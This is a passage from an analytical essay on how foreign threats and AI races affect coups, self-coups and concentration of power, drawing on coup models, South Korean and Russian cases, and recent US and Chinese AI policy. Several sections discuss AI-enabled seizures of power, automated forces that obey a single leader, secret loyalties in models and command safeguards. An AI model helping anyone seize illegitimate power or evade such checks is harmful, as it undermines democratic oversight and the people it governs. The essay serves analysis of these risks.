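| 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always prevent a coup. The general stays loyal as long as the army's strength is no more than about 2.2 against an enemy of strength 1, or 4.5 against an enemy of strength 4. McMahon and Slantchev see this pattern in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein loosened his hold on the army while it was fighting Iran for the regime's survival. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who faced only moderate threats for most of his rule, kept his army weak.

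In the model, coups occur again when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly believes the enemy is strong will build an army of about 4, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, will use it against the ruler. A ruler who wrongly believes the enemy is weak will keep the army at 2.2, which has a 35 percent chance against an enemy of strength 4, compared with 50 percent for an army of about 4. The danger is greatest when the ruler overestimates the threat.

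McMahon and Slantchev deliberately leave out how plotters win over other officers, and their general commands the whole army. This is a serious omission for ordinary coups, which depend on what officers expect of one another, but it fits an AI-enabled seizure fairly well. The formula also suggests that a foreign threat would restrain such a plotter less. Once the army is about 5.7 times as strong as the ruler's guards, only an enemy stronger than the army keeps the general loyal. If the army is 20 times as strong as the guards, the enemy has to be about 27 times as strong as them. A general whose automated forces could overwhelm everyone else in the country would have little reason to hold back because of a rival of roughly equal power.

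### Coups during wars and disputes

The statistics mostly support the view that open conflict discourages coups. Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External threats and political survival*, examined disputes between states from 1960 to 2000. A country in a militarized confrontation was about 60 percent less likely to suffer a coup attempt in the following year, so a usual risk of 5 percent would fall to 2 percent. Disputes without a military element had much less effect. The pattern also appeared when they compared each country only with itself at other times.

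The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret because rulers choose some of their disputes. If insecure rulers provoke their neighbors to distract their own generals, disputes occur where coups are already likely, and the figure understates how much disputes protect rulers. If rulers instead avoid disputes when they distrust the army, the figure overstates that protection.

Wars seem to protect rulers from coups more as they go on. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Piplani and Talmadge (2016) used event history modeling, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time. They found that the risk of a coup fell during prolonged conflict between states, and they found no sign that war raised it. They argue that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. Officers at the front have fewer chances to conspire and are less sure who would join them. Arbatli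 and Arbatli give more weight to public support for the ruler in a crisis and to the ruler's greater ability to credibly promise the army money.

McMahon and Slantchev offer a third explanation. The ruler and the generals can both see how dangerous the enemy is during a war, but their estimates can diverge during a long peace, when the threat is hypothetical. McMahon and Slantchev would therefore expect coups to be most common after years of peace, less common in a crisis and rare in a long war.

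A long rivalry without fighting may have the opposite effect from a war. Kim (2018), in *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, found that acute conflicts lowered the risk of a coup, while the chronic danger of living in a hostile region raised it. Kim (2019), in *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, argues that lasting threats to a country's territory also favor military government, because they build up the armed forces and unite the officers. The competition between the United States and China over AI is closer to chronic danger than to war. However, neither country has had a successful military coup in recent generations, and most of the countries behind Kim's results were much weaker states.

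### How threats to territory concentrate power

A foreign threat that restrains generals can also free the ruler from other limits. *Outside-In* (Gibler, 2010) describes how a foreign threat to the homeland gives opposition parties strong reasons to support the leader, even in countries that are not democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, the people or institutions that must agree before policy can change. A court or legislature that loses its powers this way does not automatically regain them when the danger passes, even if public support for the leader fades.

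Surveys suggest that many people accept this exchange. *Individual level expectations of executive authority under territorial threat* reports that people in threatened states are more likely to prefer a leader unconstrained by a legislature or other checks. Defending territory requires quick decisions, so citizens come to see checks and balances as obstacles to their safety, and the leader faces fewer opponents. Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, add that governments enlarge their armies in response to territorial threats, usually with public support.

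A foreign threat sometimes ends democracy altogether. In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler estimated the threat to territory for every democracy with a land neighbor between 1946 and 2016, and found that democracies under high threat failed more often. In *The Territorial Peace*, Gibler describes Pakistan as the typical state under threat, with an army-backed government and few checks on its power. India has faced the same dispute over Kashmir and remained a democracy, which Gibler treats as a rare exception.

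Dictators might be more likely to quarrel with their neighbors, in which case the causation would run the other way. Michael Mousseau and Yuhang Shi reported in 1999 that states approaching a war were about as likely to become more democratic as less. Gibler answers that states concentrate power when they expect conflict, long before fighting starts, so a study has to measure threats as well as wars. He and Andrew Owsiak also found that democracies between 1919 and 2001 were no more likely than other states to settle their borders. That weakens the case for reverse causation, though a poor country with a weak state may have both unsettled borders and a fragile constitution for reasons that a statistical model misses.

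On Gibler's account, rivalry with China should do fairly little to concentrate power in Washington, because no neighbor is likely to occupy American territory. Territory is more at stake for China, which regards Taiwan as part of its homeland, but its leader already faces few veto players and so has less power left to gain. However, Congress quickly gave the president wide powers of surveillance and war after the attacks of September 2001, even though those attacks threatened nobody with occupation. Fear of a rival's AI might have the same effect if people believed that it could disable power stations or the nuclear deterrent.

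### Fewer coups and more self-coups

These findings are compatible because they concern different people. The generals in Arbatli and Arbatli's study must expect a coup to leave the country exposed to its enemy. A president attempting a self-coup already commands the army and can present obedience as part of the defense effort. In the earlier rule, a foreign threat lowers the chance of success (p) for soldiers and raises it for the ruler. Powell and Thyne's count leaves out self-coups, so a study that relied only on it could find that threats made a country safer while its president was dismantling the constitution. Arbatli and Arbatli (2017) complain in *The International Determinants of Military Coup Behavior* that researchers still lack detailed information on who carries out coups, against whom and why.

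The overall effect depends on which kind of seizure was more likely to begin with. Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a coup in a given year and a 1 percent chance of a self-coup. A dispute cuts the chance of a coup by 60 percent, to 1.6 percent. If it also triples the chance of a self-coup, to 3 percent, the total still falls slightly, from 5 to 4.6 percent.

In a rich democracy the chance of a coup might be only 0.2 percent, and the same dispute would reduce it by just 0.12 percentage points. If the dispute also raised the chance of a self-coup from 1 percent to 1.12 percent, that would cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends only on the assumption, which Davidson shares, that soldiers in rich democracies are much less likely to seize power than heads of government. A foreign threat would then do more harm than good in the democracies that lead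 in AI, even if it restrains armies as effectively as Desch believed.

### Troops from the front in South Korea, 1979

South Korea has faced one of the world's most serious territorial threats since the Korean War ended in 1953 without a peace treaty. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. If foreign danger turns armies outward, South Korea's generals should have focused on defending the border instead of intervening in politics.

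In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot dead President Park Chung-hee, who had taken power in a coup in 1961. Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who led the army's security command, took charge of the murder investigation. On the night of December 12 he used the investigation as a pretext to arrest his superior, the army chief of staff Jeong Seung-hwa, without the new president's approval. Chun's ally Roh Tae-woo commanded a division that guarded the northern approaches to Seoul, and he sent one of its regiments into the capital. The American general John Wickham, who led the combined US and South Korean command, had operational control of the division, but nobody asked his permission.

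Fear of North Korea may have helped Chun that night. Wickham and the American ambassador, William Gleysteen, worried that fighting between South Korean units would invite an attack, and Wickham advised the defense minister not to move loyal troops before daylight. By dawn, Chun's men had taken the defense ministry and army headquarters. They had already accepted the risk of a clash that the officers who might have stopped them were trying to avoid. A foreign threat can therefore deter officers from resisting a coup as well as from starting one.

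The American alliance also made it safer to take troops from the front. Nearly 40,000 American soldiers were in South Korea, and Washington publicly warned the North not to exploit the situation. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, an ally weakens the enemy the plotters will have to face. The United States protested to Chun about the use of the troops but decided not to try to reverse the takeover, since that could have split the army.

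Chun used the threat more openly in May 1980, when he told Wickham that North Korea was behind the student protests and might soon attack. Wickham saw no sign of an attack and reported that the warning looked like a pretext for taking the presidency. A few days later the government extended martial law to the whole country and closed the National Assembly, and soldiers killed large numbers of civilians in the city of Gwangju. Chun became president that September, and President Reagan hosted him at the White House in February 1981.

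### The search for a pretext in South Korea, 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that blocked his program and tried to remove his officials. In October 2024, North Korea said that South Korean drones had flown over Pyongyang and dropped leaflets. South Korea's military would not say whether it had sent the drones.

On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for the operation. It found that he had approved the flights to trigger North Korean provocations and create the conditions for martial law, believing that he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains" (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). The court said that the case was essentially about exploiting tension between the two Koreas.

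A lower court had given Yoon 30 years. The High Court reduced the sentence to 23 years after interpreting the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, to cover only acts that actually damage the country's military interests. The special prosecutor's team had argued that the operation caused such damage because one drone crashed and exposed military secrets, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. Former defense minister Kim Yong-hyun also received 23 years, and Yeo In-hyung, former head of the military's counterintelligence command, received 10.

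In February 2026 a district court also sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in the first of his martial law cases to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

In autumn 2024, North Korea threatened retaliation against South Korea, put artillery units near the border on alert, and blew up sections of road that had once linked the two countries. But it did not attack, which would have given South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, a pretext for martial law. It may have had other priorities, since it was sending thousands of soldiers to help Russia. Yoon declared martial law anyway on the night of December 3, claiming that he had to protect the country from North Korean communists and "anti-state forces". North Korea's state media did not mention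 the declaration for a week. A statement celebrating the turmoil could have helped Yoon by making his claim more believable.

The US government learned of President Yoon's declaration of martial law from the news, although it had 28,500 troops in South Korea. Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell expressed "grave concern" within hours and later said that Yoon had "badly misjudged" the situation. The US government also postponed talks and an exercise on nuclear planning. These responses came too late to decide the outcome, because the National Assembly had voted against martial law less than three hours after the declaration.

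Under South Korea's constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Yoon therefore needed soldiers and police to keep lawmakers from meeting. Military controllers delayed the helicopters carrying special forces into Seoul. Lawmakers climbed over fences while crowds obstructed the troops and Assembly staff blocked the doors with furniture. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the vote to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of the soldiers and police.

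Yoon failed to convince the people whose support he needed that the country was in danger. South Koreans had lived with the North Korean threat all their lives and could see no new attack, and even the leader of Yoon's own party opposed his declaration of martial law. If a drone flight had led to an exchange of artillery fire, more lawmakers and officers might have hesitated to defy the commander-in-chief.

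The information problem was also the reverse of the one in McMahon and Slantchev's model, where a general knows that the enemy is weaker than the ruler thinks. In Seoul, the president knew that he had provoked the tension himself, and the public did not. Claims about a rival's AI would be even harder for the public to check, because the evidence would be secret intelligence about unreleased systems. A leader could exaggerate a rival's progress without sending anything across a border. If the soldiers at the Assembly had been machines built to obey the president, they might not have delayed long enough for lawmakers to vote.

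### Mass armies and political rights

Foreign danger has also expanded political rights. A ruler who needed millions of soldiers had to recruit, feed and pay them, and to trust them with weapons. People who could avoid service, desert or revolt had bargaining power. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners for the vote adopted the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote." Over the following years, parliament agreed to give nearly all men the vote. In Britain, many of the men fighting in the First World War could not vote. The reform of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30, increasing the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million.

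The era of mass armies was fairly short. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They argue that railroads made very large armies practical in the nineteenth century by letting states move and supply them, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. On this view, the public's bargaining power came partly from the military technology of the time and could be lost when that technology changed.

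Rulers did not always grant political rights in return for military service. Frederick William III of Prussia promised a constitution in 1815, after his subjects had helped defeat Napoleon, but never granted one. The Soviet Union mobilized tens of millions of people in the Second World War but gave them no real vote. Mass service seems to have produced rights mainly where people could already organize through unions, parties or an elected parliament.

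Rights have also survived the end of mass service. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and remained a democracy. But its volunteer army is still made up of citizens who can refuse an illegal order, and its government still depends on taxes from people who work. Replacing the soldiers with machines would remove the protection that comes from their ability to refuse. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, the government would depend less on workers' taxes, since it could pay for its defense by taxing a few companies or running the machines itself.

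Automation could therefore reverse the effect of a foreign threat on rights. A ruler in 1914 who feared a stronger neighbor needed more soldiers, and so had a reason to offer the public concessions in return. A ruler with automated forces would respond to the same fear by building more machines, which would leave the public with even less to bargain with. But the ruler would still need chips, electricity and engineers, so the owners of a few companies might win concessions like those conscripts once won. They could demand legal limits on the ruler, or settle for contracts and a share of power.

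## How an AI race affects who controls AI at home

A government that fears a rival's automated forces will want better ones of its own quickly. In an AI race, states or companies compete to develop more capable AI first. Critics argue that such a race would leave very few people or organizations within a country in control of the best systems. Defenders answer that competition keeps AI spread among many developers. The two sides often have different races in mind. Companies have to release what they build to win customers, but states competing for security have reasons to keep their systems secret.

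### How fear of a rival reduces access

The critics argue that if a government thinks a new AI model could shift the military balance, it will try to stop foreign spies from stealing the weights. It can vet the staff, disconnect the computers from outside networks and delay public release, but then fewer people know what the model can do.

An AI race gives the government a reason to merge the country's laboratories, because several are harder to guard than one and they divide the supply of chips and researchers. A merged project would have no domestic competitor forcing it to sell its best model, so its managers and a few officials could use that model for months while everyone else relied on older ones. Fear of falling behind would also push the armed forces to automate before anyone had decided which orders the machines should refuse.

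These steps can happen separately. A country with ten competing laboratories could still rush to automate its army, and a government could impose strict secrecy on several companies without merging them.

Secrecy can also keep out a country's own politicians more effectively than it keeps out spies. Soviet agents were reporting on the Manhattan Project well before the first atomic bomb test. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation of war spending, agreed in 1943 not to investigate the project. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming president. An AI project with similar security might escape oversight at home without stopping a rival from catching up.

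### Why an advantage abroad is also an advantage at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tests the case for an AI race against its supporters' usual assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over other states. For that to happen, the system would have to improve too fast for other states to catch up or intervene, and it would have to overcome even their nuclear deterrents. Whoever controlled such a system would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. That might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and the survival of democracy would depend on their goodwill.

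AI might instead improve gradually and spread through many economies. Other states could then keep rough military parity, and the danger of a domestic seizure of power would be smaller, but coming second in the race would also matter much less. Supporters of a race therefore cannot easily claim that winning would bring a large advantage over other states while dismissing the danger at home.

A technology that gives a country an advantage over foreign rivals does not always help its leader take power at home. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but they gave Truman no help against Congress because they could not do the work of officials or police. An AI system that could only find enemy submarines would be no more useful for this purpose. Superintelligence could help a leader both abroad and at home, because it could do the work of soldiers, police and officials as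 well as that of weapons designers.

Much also depends on how many people control the system. A state could require several institutions to approve its most important uses. Katzke and Futerman think the AI itself would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

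### One Western project or several

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note.

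A single AI project would probably concentrate power. It would have no competitor with both the skill and the motive to expose a secret loyalty in its models, and it could keep its customers without selling them its best systems. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects would, since a president would have to divide limited time among them.

The effect of pooling Western computing power on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause.

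Hadshar and Davidson consider ways to make a single project safer. For instance, the government could limit it to training and testing models and require it to share them with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But these limits would be government policy, and the people in charge could reverse or ignore them once the project was powerful enough. A company with competitors, by contrast, loses customers if it stops selling good models. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain.

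Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes a tentative case for a government-led first project, because a private one would by default answer to its chief executive or to company governance rules that were not designed to control political power. Competition between companies leaves this danger in place, but the argument does not directly contradict Hadshar and Davidson because it concerns who should lead the first project.

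More projects also mean more people in a position to attempt a seizure. As an invented example, if each project's leaders have a 2 percent chance of trying, and an attempt would succeed 60 percent of the time when there is only one project, the risk of a successful seizure is 1.2 percent. With five projects, the chance that at least one tries is about 9.6 percent, so competition makes the country safer only if it reduces an attempt's chance of success below about 12.5 percent. It might do so if competitors could detect and resist one another's plots, but not if they preferred to join the likely winner.

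### Fewer soldiers and fewer refusals

Militaries depend on obedience but leave people a little room for independent judgment. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how each level of command turns a broad order into more specific ones. An order to take an island eventually becomes a course for one ship and a target for one crew. Anyone along the way can question or delay the order, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal.

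Automation removes these people one layer at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that accompany a crewed aircraft, so that one pilot directs machines that replace several other pilots. The next step is a lead drone that is given a general objective and coordinates the rest. If this process continued all the way up, only the top commander would be left. The danger would grow long before then, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force.

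An illegal order can become much more likely to succeed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose the order fails if anyone in the chain refuses, and each person independently obeys with probability 0.9. It succeeds 12 percent of the time if it needs twenty people, and 73 percent of the time if it needs three. Real officers take cues from one another, so a long chain might protect the country less than it does in this example.

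Torges argues that once one country has automated its forces, its adversary may feel it has to do the same. Davidson and colleagues also warn that competition could rush military AI into use without adequate safeguards.

Torges proposes borrowing safeguards from nuclear command. Cryptographic codes can ensure that military machines act only on genuine orders. Dividing the force into separate parts can stop one hacked computer or disloyal officer from controlling all of it. Commanders have good reason to adopt both measures, because they protect the commanders' own control. Commanders are more likely to resist checks on the orders they give, such as requiring a second person's agreement or having machines refuse illegal commands, and these checks usually need the commander's approval.

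A foreign rival probably widens this gap, because fear of hacking is a strong reason to spend money on codes and separation but gives a president no reason to accept limits on himself. He can even argue that waiting for a second person's consent would be dangerous during an attack. Secure codes would also not stop a self-coup, since the president's illegal orders would be genuine.

### How competition spreads AI

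So far, competition has kept any one group from having strong AI to itself for long. Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capability.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days after closed models they reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months. The lag is longer for hacking, a skill that could matter more to someone plotting to seize power. Barry, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found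 that the leading open-weight model for hacking was also Chinese.

A foreign rival helps protect against exclusive access to the best AI. If an American president or company tried to keep the best AI from everyone else, opponents could download a Chinese model. If they had only American open-weight models, they would be almost three months further behind than with Chinese ones. The House committee chairmen who want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work also want more American open models, but restricting the Chinese models before good replacements exist would lengthen the period of exclusive access.

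These figures leave out unreleased models, so the true gap between insiders and everyone else is larger. Opponents would also need chips. A group with a slightly weaker model and a hundredth of the computing power could run far fewer copies of it.

A lag of a few months would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Davidson thinks automated research could deliver three years' progress in four months, which is nine times the usual pace.

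| Group of models | Lag in late 2026 | Equivalent lag at nine times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 93 days | 2.3 years |
| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | 4.4 years |
| Best open-weight model for hacking | 6–7 months | 4.5–5.3 years |

The last column assumes that only the leader speeds up. In practice, the others would start to catch up once they could automate their own research. If that took them 93 days, the leader's advantage would peak about three months after its own research sped up, then shrink. Competition would still limit exclusive access, but three months might be enough for someone plotting to seize power.

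### The risk of falling behind an autocracy

The most serious objection to critics of racing is that an autocracy might take the lead if a democracy slowed down alone. An autocrat already controls the state and would not have to overcome courts or an elected legislature before using superintelligence against other countries. Moving fast now might also give a democracy time to move slowly later.

AI could also make an autocracy last longer. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarizes an article co-written with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators need capable subordinates, but capable subordinates are also the best placed to overthrow them, so many dictators have preferred loyal but mediocre ones. AI could help by flagging suspicious changes in an official's spending or meetings, or by replacing the official. An autocracy that succeeded at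 this might avoid the incompetence and internal plots that have weakened others.

In the November 2026 forecast *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 percent chance that both conditions hold, the overall risk is 11.5 percentage points plus any risk from cases where they do not.

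In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8 percent. A company would have to overcome its government, which could see the company becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

The estimate is almost entirely judgment. Some of the probabilities are direct guesses, and others come from a simple model that uses more detailed guesses as inputs. Such a model can expose inconsistent beliefs, but small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. If a route has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the whole route has a 12.5 percent chance. At 40 percent per step, that falls to 6.4 percent, and at 60 percent it rises to 21.6 percent. The ranges nonplus gives are therefore wide. The forecast is also not fully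 independent of the other arguments about concentration, since it first appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, which also published Torges, Hadshar and Davidson.

The 23 percent also does not measure the chance of a domestic seizure of power. It includes cases where an autocrat who already controls his own country overtakes the democracies, and it leaves out cases where a president overthrows a country's constitution without gaining control of the world.

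If a democracy joins an AI race, it may reduce the chance that a rival autocracy seizes power but increase the chance that its own president does. These are the two most likely routes to a seizure of power. Suppose each has a 6 percent chance without a race. If racing cut the autocracy's chance to 4 percent and raised the president's to 7 percent, the total would fall from 12 to 11 percent. If it raised the president's chance to 9 percent instead, the total would rise to 13 percent. The forecast gives no firm basis for choosing between these assumptions.

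### Washington and its AI developers

The American government has used foreign competition to justify some of its recent AI policy. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives researchers access to federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. His order described a race for global technological dominance and compared the program's urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including competing AI companies, so the program was not the single project the commission had recommended. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, again citing a race with adversaries. That order could remove some checks on AI developers without reducing their number.

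The military's dispute with Anthropic had a weaker connection to foreign competition. By July 2025 the Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require contract terms allowing any lawful use. In his strategy, he presented speed as essential to military superiority. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

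Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to comply. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. In March a federal judge in California blocked these measures, finding that they looked like illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

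The department's main argument was that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That argument does not depend on a foreign rival. Officials also said they had to prepare for what China was doing, which is a plausible reason to want autonomous weapons but a poor one for surveillance of Americans. The department denied wanting to use AI for either purpose, so the dispute was partly about who would have the final say.

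Having several developers helped make the disagreement public, because Anthropic could refuse and then go to court. A manager in a government project would have had much less freedom to do either. But the military did not need Anthropic's consent to obtain strong AI. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar protections. Competition between developers can therefore make one developer's refusal less effective, even while it limits exclusive access to strong AI.

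In June 2026, an executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", published in the legal publication Lawfare (October 2026), describes these events as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

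Early access could help inspectors find dangerous abilities or secret loyalties before a model spreads. It could also give a president and one company a month with a system that nobody else has. At nine times the usual pace of research, 30 days would produce about nine months of progress. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers, so the legal basis for the June action was foreign danger. It is harder to tell how much that danger mattered to the officials who made the decision. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

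The government has also left much of the oversight to the companies. On September 29, AI executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in the critical commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Combined with private access for the executive branch, this would leave Congress and the courts poorly informed about an alliance between a president and a developer. Such an alliance would not require a single Western project, which does not exist.

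### State control in China

China's government had strong control over its AI companies before the current race intensified. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them. Rules that took effect in 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. These rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information, which the party would have wanted even without American competition.

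Other restrictions are more closely tied to the rivalry. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. In April 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Both measures keep skills and technology away from a competitor, but they also make it harder for developers to escape the state's control.

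Competition has given Chinese developers some bargaining power as well. In February 2025, Xi Jinping publicly met private business leaders, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Many observers saw the meeting as a sign that the government needed private companies to compete with the United States and would treat them less harshly. So far, the rivalry has not led China to combine all AI development into one project either.

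Xi also has domestic reasons to want a more obedient army. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the armed forces, after Xi had spent several years removing other commanders. A leader who distrusts his generals might want machines that reliably follow his orders even if no foreign rival were building them. Competition with the United States gives him a public reason to buy them and makes it harder for officers to object.

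## Whether a rival could detect and stop an AI-enabled seizure in a great power

A state that competes in AI also spies on its competitors, so it might be among the first to learn that someone in a rival country was using AI to seize power. It would then need a reason to intervene and a way to do so in time. No state has yet had to decide whether to intervene in such a case. The nearest precedents are two struggles for control of a nuclear superpower, which the United States watched unfold in Moscow in August 1991 and the autumn of 1993.

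### The coup attempt of August 1991

Washington had some warning of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president. Gorbachev recalled twenty years later that President George H. W. Bush had called him a few weeks before the coup to warn him about his safety, citing information from Moscow's mayor (AFP, 2011). Gorbachev still went on holiday to Crimea, where the plotters detained him. They included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov.

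On August 19, 1991, the first morning of the attempted coup in the Soviet Union, a reporter asked Bush what he could do to affect events. Bush (1991), in *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters in Kennebunkport, Maine*, said there was "very little we can do" except restate Western principles together with the European allies. He put economic aid on hold but kept the new treaty on nuclear missiles, which served American interests and which the plotters had promised to honor. He also avoided the emergency line to Moscow, because people associated it with military trouble. Later that day, Bush (1991), in *Statement on the Attempted Coup in the Soviet Union*, condemned the coup and promised to do nothing that would make it look legitimate, but added that the United States had no interest in a new cold war.

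Bush telephoned Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who was leading the resistance, on August 20. People outside the Russian parliament had expected the call sooner. Brookings' *A Front-Row Seat for the Russian Coup of '91*, by a witness married to an American diplomat, says the delay of about a day felt like a betrayal. The witness later learned that the administration had at least toyed with accepting the coup.

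The United States may also have helped in secret. Cockburn (1994), in *US agents helped Yeltsin break coup*, summarized an investigation by the journalist Seymour Hersh, who reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had decoded Kryuchkov's and Yazov's conversations and their calls to military commanders. According to Hersh, Bush had the information passed to Yeltsin, who could then see which commanders supported the coup. An American specialist also went to the parliament building to secure Yeltsin's communications. The report relies heavily on an unnamed official.

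The White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Republic, USSR* (1991) records Yeltsin giving a different impression at the time. When Bush asked him for suggestions on August 21, Yeltsin replied that he could see nothing the Americans could do, "technical or any other way", apart from publicity and moral support. This does not refute Hersh, since Yeltsin refused to discuss other sensitive plans over that telephone line and would probably not have mentioned secret American help.

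In the same call, Yeltsin said that tens of thousands of people had stopped the troops from storming the parliament, and that an airborne commander had disobeyed the Defense Ministry and joined his side. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011) calls the army's role decisive, and *Night of the Living Coup*, by the NSA historian Hanyok, says the coup failed after several commanders refused to fire on their own citizens.

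American support probably helped a little. Yeltsin told the Russian parliament about it, and the deputies were pleased. If Hersh was right, the intercepts helped more than the statements, because knowing which officers are wavering is very valuable in a coup. But the help depended on officers who could waver. It also had a drawback unrelated to retaliation. William Odom, a former head of the NSA, called the disclosure a terrible trade-off, since Moscow now knew that the Americans could read its most secure messages.

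### The assault on parliament in October 1993

Two years later Yeltsin carried out a self-coup. On September 21, 1993, after a long struggle over economic reform and his own powers, he dissolved the Russian parliament by decree. An embassy official considered this "clearly outside the law" in a memoir published by AFSA, the association of American diplomats, but also blamed parliament for blocking the normal work of government.

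Western governments knew about the plan in advance because Yeltsin had sent his foreign minister to tell four Western ambassadors, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents. President Bill Clinton telephoned Yeltsin right after the announcement to give his full support. He also asked for democratic elections and mentioned that a $2.5 billion aid package was still before Congress. On October 4 tanks shelled the parliament building, and the assault killed at least 150 people by the official count. Clinton congratulated Yeltsin the next day and did not ask about the dead. Secretary of State Warren Christopher later praised Yeltsin's "superb handling" of the crisis.

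This support seems to have had little influence on the Russian generals, whose cooperation Yeltsin needed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) reports that the Defense Ministry's leaders met on September 22, after Clinton had promised his support, and voted unanimously to stay neutral. They did not agree to act until armed crowds had attacked the mayor's office and the television center on October 3. Even then, Yeltsin had to go to the ministry in the middle of the night, and when his prime minister asked for suggestions there, no one answered. The defense minister, Pavel Grachev, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Gaidar's Revolution* that he had demanded a written order first.

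Western opposition might have mattered more than Western support did. A public threat to withhold the $2.5 billion would have given the reluctant generals another reason to stay neutral. Nobody made that threat, so the case shows only that a foreign power with some leverage over a self-coup chose not to use it.

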